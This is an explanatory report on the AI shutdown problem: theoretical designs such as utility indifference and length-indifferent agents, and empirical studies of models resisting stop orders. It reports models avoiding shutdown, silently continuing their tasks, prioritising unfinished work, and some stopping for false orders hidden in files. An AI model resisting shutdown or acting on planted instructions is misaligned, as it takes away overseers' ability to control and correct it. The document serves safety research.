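An agent rewarded for being shut down will try to stop people pressing the shutdown button if the reward is too small, and will try to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. Only a reward close to the value of continuing to run removes both motives, and that value changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

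A technique called utility indifference gives an agent that is shut down the same utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the shutdown button. The agent then has no reason to use resources to change the chance of a press. One problem Soares and colleagues identify is that the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make sure that other systems obey the button. For example, when writing software to control construction machinery, it would leave out the shutdown function to save a second.

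The other problem is that the agent could gain by having itself shut down whenever it has bad luck. Suppose it will score 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a small mechanical arm that presses the agent's shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the agent scores 10, so the rule would also give it 10 points for shutting down on tails. The agent would build the arm because, by its own count, doing so would guarantee 10 points instead of an average of 5. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no method that met all their requirements.

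Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so means giving up something else they value. The theorems assume, among other things, that the agent can rank shorter and longer lives against each other, so one response is to train agents that lack such a ranking. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the resulting design, in which an agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. It may prefer writing ten programs in two days to writing nine in two days, but it has no preference between a one-day life and a two-day life.

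Suppose an agent can write five programs a day. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping after one day and a 10 per cent chance of stopping after two. Resisting would reverse those chances but use up the time needed to write one program. An ordinary agent expects to write 5.5 programs if it allows shutdown and 8.5 if it resists, so it resists. The new kind of agent compares its options separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, because it gives the agent five programs instead of four if it runs for one day, and ten instead of nine if it runs for two.

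This reasoning works only when resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off however long it runs. An agent could still block a shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button because that was the most convenient site. More importantly for energy and compute, the design doesn't make an agent want fewer resources. It would still prefer the eight programs it might write in a day with 40 stolen chips to the five it would write without them. The design would make the off switch more reliable, but it wouldn't remove the motive for theft.

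In work that Thorstad discusses, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in gridworlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. They learned to choose the game's length almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The objection is strongest when running longer is harmless and useful, as when a machine needs to stay charged until it finishes a job. But when an owner wants to decide how long the system runs, an agent that doesn't try to extend its own time is working as intended.

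Thorstad also doubts that shutdown is as hard as the theorems suggest. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then treat the request as evidence that something is wrong. Thorstad adds that the dog isn't perfectly obedient, but "he will not eat me". This is a fair criticism of the inference from imperfect alignment to catastrophe, but it depends on the AI caring at least a little about what people want. That is less certain for a model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it.

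### What developers use in 2026

The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from small settings. The off-switch game is a mathematical model, attainable utility preservation passed its tests on small grids, and Carey's quantilizers played simple games. Work on agents that don't care how long they run has only begun to include language models. Training with a limited horizon is further along, because researchers have tried it on language-model agents.

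Developers of leading models rely more on describing good behaviour in words and training models to behave that way. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. In it, the company asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways and not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, though Claude may disagree openly. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits has a similar purpose. Developers and outside researchers then test the finished models for behaviour such as taking unnecessary privileges, as the SysAdmin experiment did.

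This approach depends on models applying what they have learned to situations they haven't met. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar modelled an agent that is equally likely to have learned any goal consistent with its training, and concluded that it would probably avoid shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad answers that modern models learn general concepts, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. That is probably right for most ordinary cases, but it is harder to be sure that a model would apply what it has learned to taking over a data centre, because no developer can let it practise on a real one.

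The wording of an instruction can strongly affect whether a model allows itself to be shut down. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains much of the resistance, but an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right words.

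In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test of newer models. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, cut them off at various points, inserted an order to stop and observed what the model did next. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of responses on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on tasks in a command-line terminal and 1.4 per cent on recorded sessions with real developers.

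Biyani and colleagues also ran the terminal tasks without the signature check and hid false orders in files that the agents read while working. A good agent should obey the real orders and ignore the false ones.

| Model | Failed to obey a real order it could check | Failed to obey a real order it couldn't check | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
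| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 obeyed every order to stop that it could verify, ignored nearly a quarter of those it couldn't, and obeyed only one false order. That looks more like caution about impostors than a wish to keep running. Gemini's readiness to stop could let an attacker halt its work by hiding a sentence in a file. Adding a signature that agents can verify, a simple technical measure, increased Fable 5's compliance by more than any difference in character between it and the other models could explain.

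On the real developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Nearly a fifth of the failures there were harmless in intent, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In others, the model put its task first. When Kimi K3 learned that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Without the signature check, 77 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning that the agent carried on without refusing the order.

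These refusals were mostly small, and an operator could have ended the sessions by force. But even a low failure rate can leave many agents running in a large group. If 1,200 agents, the number involved in the Hugging Face incident, received a stop order and failed to comply at the average rate for terminal tasks, about 43 would keep working.

The results for longer work are mixed. On the programming tasks, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because models prioritised finishing work that was nearly done. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. On the terminal tasks, failures peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Biyani and colleagues measured progress through a conversation, not hours or days, and they tested each model alone. A month-long project would give an agent much more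 unfinished work to protect.

Competition could add to that pressure, because an agent that stops or stays within its allowance may lose to one that doesn't. The shutdown tests included no rivals, so the closest evidence comes from the Hugging Face attack, in which at least one agent carried on partly because its peers were doing the same.
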